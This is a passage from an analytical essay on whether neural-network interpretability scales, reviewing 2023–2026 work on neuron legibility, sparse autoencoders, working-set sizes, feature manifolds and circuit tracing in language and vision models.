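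He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found the network "broadly legible at every scale", though the concepts changed. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, the small versions should have combined unrelated things instead.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes a more extreme experiment from the essay. In InceptionV1, Cammarata chose a layer that information can't bypass, cut it from 480 neurons to 10, and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable but broader than before. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle. Cammarata also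 found that features from a sparse autoencoder responded several times more broadly than the neurons themselves. If that is true of other networks, the scores in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* may partly reflect the autoencoders it used.

This is evidence that parts are clear at every size, which is a different claim from premise 1. The label "cars" can predict the activations of a neuron in a small network as well as "sports cars" predicts those of a neuron in a large network, and the two neurons would then get the same clarity score. Broad labels are risky, though, because a label that covers enough will fit almost anything.

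The same risk affects Cammarata's new account of the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Leiphone, a fox's pointed face, flames and the spray from a fireboat also activate it positively, while round faces, balls and wheels activate it negatively. Older tools generated an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs, these images contained whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detects. Cammarata's method stays closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and examines both positive and negative activations.

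If he is right, this neuron was always clear and only the tools have changed. The label "V shape" would be more convincing if people could use it alone to predict the neuron's response to new photographs. In the 2023 experiment, crowd workers did slightly worse on ConvNeXt's units than on GoogLeNet's, but Cammarata found more than 99 percent of the neurons in a ConvNeXt's last layer clear. Better tools could explain this difference too, but so could the choice of layer or a more lenient judge.

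### Language models: from 2 percent to 90 percent

The two usual baselines for language models date from 2023, and both are very low. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. About 1.7 percent of those neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

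Cammarata's 2026 audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense model with about 32 billion weights, produced very different results. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7 percent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

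Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and asks readers not to rely too heavily on the 90 percent figure. It depends greatly on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it responds to one thing if only strong activations count and perhaps three if they all do. The figure also depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. Counting only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples were relatively small. He included a single score only because early reviewers felt lost without one.

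Errors in the tools can also lower the score. When a tool reported "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron, the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

The 90 percent figure is also for poles, whereas the 2023 figures are for neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of neurons. Even then, the two poles of a neuron could have unrelated jobs. This difference accounts for only a small part of the change since 2023, but it means that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable.

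Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron also starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron was mixing unrelated things.

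A few short steps can connect almost any two concepts, which is a problem for this idea. Leiphone gives an example in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers spreads to other yellow things, to round things, to a dog in a field of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. A researcher who looked for such a path between two things chosen at random would often find one. Cammarata has better evidence because he watched neurons grow during training. It would be stronger still if he had predicted where a neuron would spread next. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes several critics who doubt his broader conclusions. inneratom-ai has announced an independent labelling study to test the 90 percent figure.

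### Descriptions that predict what a neuron does

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, instead of judging whether the neurons looked clear. To find out how many jobs a neuron has, they traced which earlier parts of the model drive its activation and which later parts use its output, then grouped the cases that worked the same way. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, deals mostly with Colorado and only rarely with tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning that they have several distinct jobs.

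AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each one. Another model, acting as judge, received only the description and had to use it in several ways:

- **Detection.** The judge had to say whether the neuron would activate strongly in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** It predicted the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off, put the predicted activations in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The answer was 73 percent of what was repairable. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.10, and all of that was repairable, the description would bring the rise down to 0.027.
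- **Writing.** It wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most demanding of these, because a vague or mistaken description would repair very little. Detection against random text is fairly easy. Someone who knows only that a neuron responds to American states could tell a passage about Colorado from a random one, but not from one about Utah.

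The simulation result also applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is in the top or bottom 3 percent of its range, and a separate test suggested that a model loses little without its weakest activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* looked at the whole range and found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a particular concept were consistently polysemantic. But different concepts produced activations of different strengths, with little overlap. The two results may therefore be compatible, since a neuron could have one clear role when it is strongly active and others when it is not.

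In mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, neurons may look selective partly because the router has already sorted the text. inneratom-ai tested two other mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

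### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons describe the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at the fixed list of numbers that each neuron adds to the residual stream. This list could have a single meaning even when very different texts activate the neuron.

To read these outputs they used the J-lens, a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Elie's *J-space, open models* explains that researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer while the model reads text, and record how the final layer changes. They average this over many texts and convert the result into scores for tokens. In the small network that completed "The dog chased the", no layers come after the neuron, so the lens would show that each unit of activation adds 2 to the score for "cat". In a real model,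 the lens also includes the typical effect of all the later layers.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by the subjects that activate it, because they are otherwise unrelated. An automated description of the texts that activate it didn't mention "John".

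Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers the older objection that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer. (They also studied facts that are spread over many neurons, which is a question about how parts combine.)

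A clear output is only part of what someone might want to know about a neuron. A person checking for misuse would care whether the model is dealing with scripture or with cracking passwords, but couldn't tell from the output "John". If neurons are judged by output alone, one can count as clean even if the texts that activate it share only a word. Shone and Dunlap's 1 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent therefore measure different kinds of clarity.

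### Size, tools or design

Some of the improvement since 2023 comes from better tools. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that writes an explanation of a neuron, checks it against the neuron's activations and revises it. In three open models, its explanations matched neurons' activations better than those of methods that make only one attempt. The methods were compared on the same neurons, so the models' size and capability can't explain the difference.

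Design also affects how clear single parts are, even when capability stays the same. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares an ordinary dense model with one that has the same loss but allows only a few neurons to be active at a time. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons, then used each description to sort 20 new texts into those that activated the neuron and those that didn't. It sorted 86.6 percent correctly for the sparse model, which was 43 percent better in relative terms than for the dense one. The dense model's score must therefore have been about 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This fits poorly with the idea that ordinary networks are already clean, unless GPT-4o-mini was too weak to describe neurons that a better tool could describe clearly.

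Capability can also change while size stays the same. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained transformers with about 142,000 weights to predict letters from a process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor would keep track of how likely each state is, so he tested how accurately a simple formula could read those three probabilities from the model's last layer. For most of training, the probabilities became easier to read as the predictions improved. But when he trained one model ten times longer, the read-out eventually became somewhat less accurate and then appeared to level off. The representation was also spread over a whole layer, and he knew in advance what to look for, which nobody does with a commercial language model.

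Cammarata believes that clarity rises with capability. According to Leiphone, when someone asked whether his approach would work on future architectures, he replied that better-performing models are easier to interpret. The foundation models that people found harder to understand than a weaker model of the same size are a counterexample, at least for image models. His own series of InceptionV1 networks doesn't show clarity rising with size either, since he found all of them legible.

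Of the three claims, the claim that parts become clearer as models grow has the weakest evidence. Only one pair of vision transformers supports it, and a 2023 experiment found no effect across nine models. The claim that tools have improved has the strongest evidence, which comes from studying the same neurons twice. Parts may plausibly be clear at every size, and the retrained image networks give this some direct support. For language models, the evidence comes mainly from audits of large models. The 2023 baselines come from much smaller models, which today's agents might or might not find clear.

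Researchers could settle this by running the tests of Tigges and colleagues on that one-layer model and on every size of one model family, such as Gemma 3, which ranges from 270 million to 27 billion weights. If the small models did as well as the large ones, tools would explain most of the jump from 1.7 to 90 percent.

For now, a weaker form of premise 1 is safer, namely that typical parts stay about as clear as models grow, while their concepts become finer. Finer concepts also mean more descriptions to read. Cammarata's shrunken layer needs ten descriptions to cover all its neurons, while the original layer needs 480, even if each is just as clear.

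## How many parts there are and how many act at once

Premise 2 is that larger models have more parts and that those parts interact in more ways. A larger network nearly always has more neurons, but the first claim is still worth testing because someone explaining one prediction needs to know only about the neurons that affected it.

A model's inventory is all the parts it has, and its working set is the parts it needs for one token. A decision tree that has more than a million questions but uses only 20 for each patient's prediction has a large inventory and a tiny working set. To explain one prediction, we mainly need to understand the working set, but to rule out a behaviour on every possible text, we need to understand the inventory.

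Neurons are easy to count. The open model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in total. *Neuron Persona Library* describes an experiment that pushed each neuron up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" in each of the 884,736 cases. In about 4 percent of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus. Software can therefore test every neuron in a model this size, although one question reveals little about what a neuron normally does.

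An inventory can also include parts that do nothing. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied models with 125 million to 66 billion weights from OPT, an older family. They found that many neurons in the early layers never activated on a large and varied collection of text.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

The number of parts that act at once is harder to measure than the total. In most recent models, the activation function rarely outputs exactly zero, so nearly every neuron is at least slightly active on every token. Researchers have to find out which activations are too weak to matter.

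To test how many neurons a model needs for each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest activations in each layer, set the rest to zero and measured how much the loss rose. For example, if a layer's activations are 4, −3, 0.2 and −0.1, keeping the strongest two leaves 4, −3, 0 and 0. If the loss barely changes, the model didn't need the other two neurons for that token.

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. According to *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*, each of the model's 40 layers has a shared expert that always runs and 256 others, from which the router chooses eight for each token. The eight chosen experts have 512 neurons each, or 4,096 in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of these, the loss rose by 2.9 percent.

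| Expert neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Per layer | In all 40 layers |
|---|---|---|
| In the inventory | 131,072 | about 5.2 million |
| In the experts the router chooses | 4,096 | about 164,000 |
| Kept in the test | 320 | 12,800 |

The test therefore kept about 8 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts, but only a quarter of one percent of all the expert neurons in the model, because the router had already excluded most of them before the test began.

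A 2.9 percent rise in loss is small. A loss of 2.00 would rise to about 2.06, which is like lowering the probability of the correct token from 13.5 to 12.8 percent. But Tigges and colleagues have a subsection on restoring reasoning by using activations where both of a neuron's sums are negative, which suggests that removing weak activations hurt reasoning more than the average showed.

The result may also depend on the text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants to see the same tests on text unlike ordinary documents, such as gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. If the working set is much larger on such text, an average over ordinary documents would understate its size in the cases that matter most for safety.

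The 8 percent figure also excludes the shared expert, which the test left untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. This fits a shared expert with 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is about 18 percent of 4,096 + 512. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, including those in the shared expert, and removed the weakest, the model needed 12 percent of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent.

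### Smaller shares, larger numbers

To see how the working set changes with size, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts, with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The study measured the share of its neurons each model had to keep on each token for loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The last column below shows, for each family, the average growth in that number each time the number of weights doubles.

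| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 1.4× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.2× |

Gemma 3 shows how the share can fall while the number rises. The smallest model needs 37.9 percent of its neurons, and 14,000 is 37.9 percent of about 37,000. The largest needs 21.5 percent, and 286,000 is 21.5 percent of about 1.33 million. The total has grown 36-fold and the share has shrunk to 0.57 of what it was, so the number needed has grown by

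36 × (21.5 / 37.9) ≈ 20

For the working set to stay the same size, the share would have had to fall to about 1 percent.

The number of neurons needed per token still grows more slowly than the model. Over this range, Gemma 3's weights increase 100-fold, while the neurons needed per token increase 20.5-fold. For Granite, the neurons needed increase only 1.4-fold. Most of this difference arises because the Gemma models span a wider range of sizes, but Granite's number also grows less each time the model doubles in size. The smallest Granite model already has 2 billion weights, so this may be because growth slows down in larger models, or the two families might differ. The leading commercial models are far outside the range of sizes studied.

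How the study sets its limit may also account for some of the rise. A limit of 2.9 percent is stricter for a better model, because a loss of 3 may rise by 0.087 but a loss of 2 by only 0.058. Each model also has to nearly match its own performance. If Gemma 3 27B only had to predict as well as the 270M model, it might need far fewer than 286,000 neurons, perhaps even fewer than 14,000. In that case the extra neurons would be needed for the larger model's extra ability, and someone explaining only the simpler abilities could ignore many of them.

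Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link between size and working set. inneratom-ai found that the working set grew from Granite 1B-A400M to Granite 3B-A800M, mostly because the larger model has more layers. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about 184,000 active neurons per token, and its working set is 12 percent of those, or about 22,000. The dense Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights has a working set of 31,000. So a model almost 60 times as large can have a smaller working set if a router first excludes most of its neurons.

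The router's choices still need explaining. A clustering test by inneratom-ai on two other models suggested that these choices may account for much of the neurons' apparent cleanness. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee also found that expert neurons are less polysemantic than neurons in dense networks, and that the difference grows as routers select a smaller fraction of experts.

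inneratom-ai invited objections, especially from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Tigges and Cammarata work. On 29 November 2026, a day after the post appeared, it had no comments.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) independently support part of the finding in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. They kept a layer's strongest activations until these made up a chosen fraction of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. For instance, if the activations are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 10, a fraction of 0.8 keeps only the first two. They then looked for the largest share of activations they could set to zero while a model kept 99 percent of its accuracy on nine sets of test questions. In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, larger models generally needed a smaller share of their activations.

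A model also tended to tolerate more zeros on tasks where it was more accurate. Since larger models usually answer more questions correctly, the trend may partly reflect how easy the questions are for them. The measure is a share, so whether the corresponding number of neurons rises also depends on how fast the total grows, as in Gemma 3.

Training also affects how many parts act at once. *BitSparse* (2026) measured models with a variant of ReLU that gives exact zeros. In a model with 162 million weights, about half of the activations were zero at the start of training, and the share soon rose to 82 percent. In a model with 8 billion weights it was about 93 percent, but that model also had a different design, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. Developers can reduce activity much further by penalizing it during training. The models trained this way in *Sparser, Faster,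 Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) average fewer than 30 active neurons per layer, though the number varies a lot between tokens and layers.

If neurons are the parts, the first half of premise 2 holds for ordinary dense models of the sizes tested, but developers can build models for which it doesn't hold.

A whole text can use much more of the model than any single token does. If each token used a random 21.5 percent of the neurons in Gemma 3 27B, ten tokens would together use 91 percent of them. Real tokens in the same text probably share many neurons, so the total should grow more slowly. Still, someone who wants to know what the model can do on any text has to study more than the neurons that one token needs.

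### Dictionaries with millions of entries

Researchers who think neurons are the wrong units need to count features instead. A sparse autoencoder can't determine that number, because researchers choose how many entries its dictionary has before training begins.

They chose very large numbers in 2024. Anthropic's largest dictionary for its model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries, and OpenAI's for GPT-4 had 16 million. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), which describes the GPT-4 dictionary, gives a formula for how the error in rebuilding GPT-4's activations falls as researchers spend more computing power on the autoencoder:

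error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here C is the computing power used for the autoencoder, as a fraction of that used to train GPT-4. An error of 1 would mean that the autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average activations. When C rises from a millionth to a hundred-thousandth, the error falls from about 0.27 to 0.24. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the second term by 18 percent but leaves the 0.09 unchanged, so if the formula kept holding, no amount of computing power would get this kind of autoencoder's error below 0.09. The formula is a fit to results from one layer near the end of the model, so other layers or methods might have lower errors.

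Those dictionaries are now dated. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share such tools, lists dictionaries for newer open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. But even a newer, larger dictionary would not by itself show that a model has more features, because the extra entries may not represent additional features.

Some of the additional entries in a larger dictionary represent concepts that the smaller one missed. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe the simplest case, where every feature is either present or absent and needs exactly one entry. A dictionary with N entries then does best by covering the N most common features. They note that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries learned concepts roughly in order of frequency.

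Other entries in the larger dictionary divide up a feature that the smaller one already had, which is called feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary might have one entry for legal language, while a larger one has separate entries for contracts, court rulings and statutes. All three may be easy to interpret, but the model is the same and only the researchers' description of it is longer.

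### One concept, many entries

Feature splitting is especially likely to inflate the count if a concept is not a single direction. The days of the week are the usual example. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that an efficient learner would represent them as a circle, so that moving to the next day is always the same small turn. On this view, the concept is a curved region, or manifold, and each day is a point on it.

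The difference matters when researchers try to change which concept a model represents. If they push activations in a straight line from Monday to Friday, the activations pass close to the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any day. Balsam thinks this explains why steering a model too strongly often produces gibberish, and says that following the curve works far better.

A sparse autoencoder has to cover such a circle with straight directions. Suppose it has four entries, pointing right, up, left and down. To rebuild a point halfway between right and up, it needs 0.71 of each, so its dictionary numbers add up to 1.41. If it had an entry that pointed straight at the halfway point, it would need only that one, at 1. Since training penalises the sum, there is a reason to add the extra entry. The most that any point on the circle requires is:

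| Entries around the circle | Largest sum needed to rebuild a point exactly |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

Each added entry reduces the loss, though by less than the one before. When Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a circle, the autoencoders covered the circle with more and more entries, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of them.

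These entries compete with rare features for places in the dictionary. Whether they win depends on two rates in Michaud and colleagues' model. The first, α, measures how quickly features become rarer as one goes down the list from the most common. The second, β, measures how quickly the loss on a curved feature falls as it gets more entries. If β is smaller than α, the loss on common curved features falls so gradually that it remains worthwhile to keep adding entries to them. The number of different features that a dictionary with N entries finds then grows only as

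N^((1 + β) / (1 + α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, the exponent is 0.8, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 6.3 times as many features. In one of their simulations, where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. Most of the other entries went to the curved feature.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries have this problem, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. But when they let points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the autoencoders stopped dividing the region so finely. If real features vary in the same way, most dictionary entries may represent different things.

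Balsam describes block-sparse featurizers, newer tools that drop the assumption behind this problem by giving each dictionary entry a short list of numbers instead of one. In an image model, a single entry can represent a rabbit, with the ears and face in different places within the entry. The days of the week could also be a single entry, where an ordinary dictionary might use seven or 24.

Researchers can also count pieces of the weights instead of patterns in the activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide each table of weights into simple pieces that add up to the original. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. The researchers search for combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal would change the output, and train the pieces until such removals have little effect on it.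 According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a language model with 67 million weights has about 10,000 pieces in total.

This method should be less prone to splitting, and Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting than with methods based on activations. Suppose the method divided the mechanism for legal language into two half-strength copies, one for contracts and one for court rulings. Removing the "rulings" copy would weaken the output on a contract, so the model would need both copies for every legal text. Training favours needing as few pieces as possible, so it would merge the copies.

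The count may also be lower than the number of neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that the method found fewer pieces in use in the MLP blocks than those blocks have neurons. A dictionary of the same model could have many times more entries than neurons. But the model is tiny by current standards, and no one yet knows how the number of pieces grows with model size.

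Even counting directions may not give the number of parts, because one direction can have several effects. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but produced an unrelated third behaviour when added together. A list with one label per direction could therefore leave out a lot of what those directions can do. Hewitt designed these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that ordinary features do.

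### More to learn or only more detail

Growth in the number of parts matters less if the new parts are only finer versions of old ones. In Cammarata's image networks, neurons for particular kinds of car replaced the neuron for cars in general. Someone who already understands the general neuron may have little left to learn about the more specific ones.

Suppose a small language model has one neuron for American states, and a larger model has fifty, one per state, each of which raises the score for its state's capital. The larger model has fifty times as many of these neurons, but one sentence and a list of states describe them all. If the neuron for Georgia also responds to the country, describing that takes one more sentence. The description gets long only if most of the fifty neurons have peculiarities.

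Some entries in a larger dictionary only add detail. In an extreme case, the entries lie around a circle, and someone who knows that the days of the week form a circle learns nothing from the 24th entry. Other entries represent rare concepts that were absent from the smaller dictionary, and these do add something to understand. A raw count includes both kinds equally, so a 20-fold increase could mean anything from slightly more to understand to 20 times as much.

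Researchers could try to tell these apart by merging parts. They could replace the activations of the fifty state neurons with a single shared signal and see which predictions get worse. If the model only mixed up state capitals, the extra neurons would hold only detail about states. If it also got worse at tax law or at telling Georgia the state from Georgia the country, the extra neurons would be doing more than the short description covers.

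Whether the detail matters depends on what someone wants to know. Labeling a group of neurons "chemistry" may be enough to tell whether the model can help with homework. Telling whether the model knows how to make one particular nerve agent requires more detail, since that knowledge might depend on a few of the finest-grained neurons in the group.

Grouping also works only to the extent that the parts in a group combine with other parts in similar ways. Balsam compares a list of features to the periodic table, which gives some information about the world but much less than chemistry does, because chemistry is about how the elements combine.

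## How parts combine into behaviour

According to premise 2, interactions multiply along with the parts. This matters mainly if good labels for the parts are not enough to explain what a system does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Its parts are very well understood. Each of its 3,510 transistors is a simple switch, and other researchers had photographed the chip, mapped every connection and built a simulation accurate enough to run video games.

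Jonas and Kording treated this simulated chip as if it were a brain. They applied standard neuroscience methods to it as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Method | What it recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Groups with different jobs, such as storing a value or inverting a signal | How the groups work together |
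| Switch off one transistor at a time | Which transistors each game needs | What those transistors do |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | Some transistors that track brightness closely | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Use one region's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences, such as the registers (small stores for numbers) on the accumulator (which holds results) | The accumulator's influence on the registers |
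| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip uses those signals |

The second method gave results that were correct but easy to misread. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games, because these transistors carry out simple steps, such as part of an addition, that only some of the games needed as they started. A researcher might mistake one of them for a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

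Electrical engineers do understand this chip. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the section that carries it out, such as the one that adds two numbers. Then it reads the next instruction. None of the methods produced this account, even though Jonas and Kording had complete data and could do any experiment they liked.

The chip is an extreme case, because we learn much less about a transistor's role from the label "switch" than about a neuron's from the label "Texas". Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains. They also think they would have learned more from switching off transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers who study language models can do something close to that, because they choose the prompts and can compare two that differ by one word.

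### Tracing one prompt

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model got from one prompt to one predicted token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it as follows:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the residual stream before an MLP block and predicts what the block will add, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature can also contribute to the predictions for later blocks.
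2. They run the original model on the chosen prompt and record which earlier tokens each attention unit draws on. From here on, they hold this fixed.
3. They replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder. Its predictions are imperfect, so they add whatever is missing on this prompt as "error nodes", which have no interpretation.
4. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from input tokens, earlier features and error nodes. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph.
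5. They remove the features and arrows that contribute least to the predicted token.
6. They read the texts that activate the remaining features, label them, and group features that seem to do the same job.
7. They return to the original model, turn a group up or down, and check whether the prediction changes as the graph implies.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024. The model correctly answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which push the model to name a capital city. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features then both activate features that raise the score for "Austin". A weaker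 arrow also runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

Step 4 is simple arithmetic. Suppose the "say Austin" feature receives these contributions (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 57% |
| Say a capital | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 29% |
| Dallas, directly | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Error node | | | 0.1 | 5% |

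The same calculation for the Texas feature would show how much of its activation came from Dallas. Researchers can trace the prediction back to the words of the prompt by repeating this calculation for every feature.

A graph like this is only a hypothesis until step 7. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, taken from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap should not have produced the capital of California. The experiment is strong evidence that the model works out the state on the way to the answer.

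Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Pruning in step 5 typically removed about nine-tenths of a graph's nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour that the full graph explained. Grouping in step 6 simplified the graphs further but depended on the researchers' judgment.

The method also leaves out some of the computation from the start. Because it holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt but not why attention moved it there. Error nodes stand in for whatever the transcoder failed to capture, without explaining it. Without error nodes, the transcoder for an 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied predicted the same next token as the original model only about half the time.

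*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, estimates that understanding one circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt with only tens of words. Today's models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. At three hours for every 50 words, a 5,000-word chain of reasoning would take 300 hours, assuming the effort doesn't grow faster than the text. AI agents could do much of this analysis, and Anthropic suggested using them.

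### The same question in neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits for the same kind of question without a transcoder. They used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly, so their circuits have no error nodes.

For the Dallas question, their software found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the answer. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Turning any group except "state" up or down changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

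Two teams found the same steps in different models using different kinds of parts. This is impressive because an artefact of the transcoder could not explain both results. But Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to look for, and their simplified circuit leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Some of those may do the same jobs as the 23 it keeps, and others may do something the six groups don't cover. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built a system that groups and describes the neurons automatically.

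### From one prompt to a rule

The Dallas graph shows how the model answered one question. One graph can't establish that the model always finds the state first and then the capital, because that is a rule about many prompts. For some cities, the direct arrow from city to capital might be stronger than the path through the state. The model may handle a question about Hollywood differently from one about a small town because its training data so often places Hollywood in California.

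Arora and colleagues looked for a rule by testing one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of this type. They varied its activation from zero to twice the normal level, and in most of the questions they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So the neuron has a similar role in many prompts, but either the rule has exceptions or other neurons sometimes fill that role.

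A rule that succeeds on all 50 test questions may still have exceptions. If it failed on 6 percent of such questions, a random sample of 50 would have about a 5 percent chance of containing no failures.

Weights are another place to look for a rule, because they stay the same for every prompt. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared a network to a compiled computer program whose source code nobody has. Labels for neurons are like variable names, he said, and the weights are the instructions. A variable called "car" could contain anything, so a reader checks the line that defines it. For InceptionV1's car neuron, that line is the weights connecting it to its window and wheel detectors. Those detectors are defined in the same way by weights from earlier layers, and a patient reader can follow the definitions back to the pixels.

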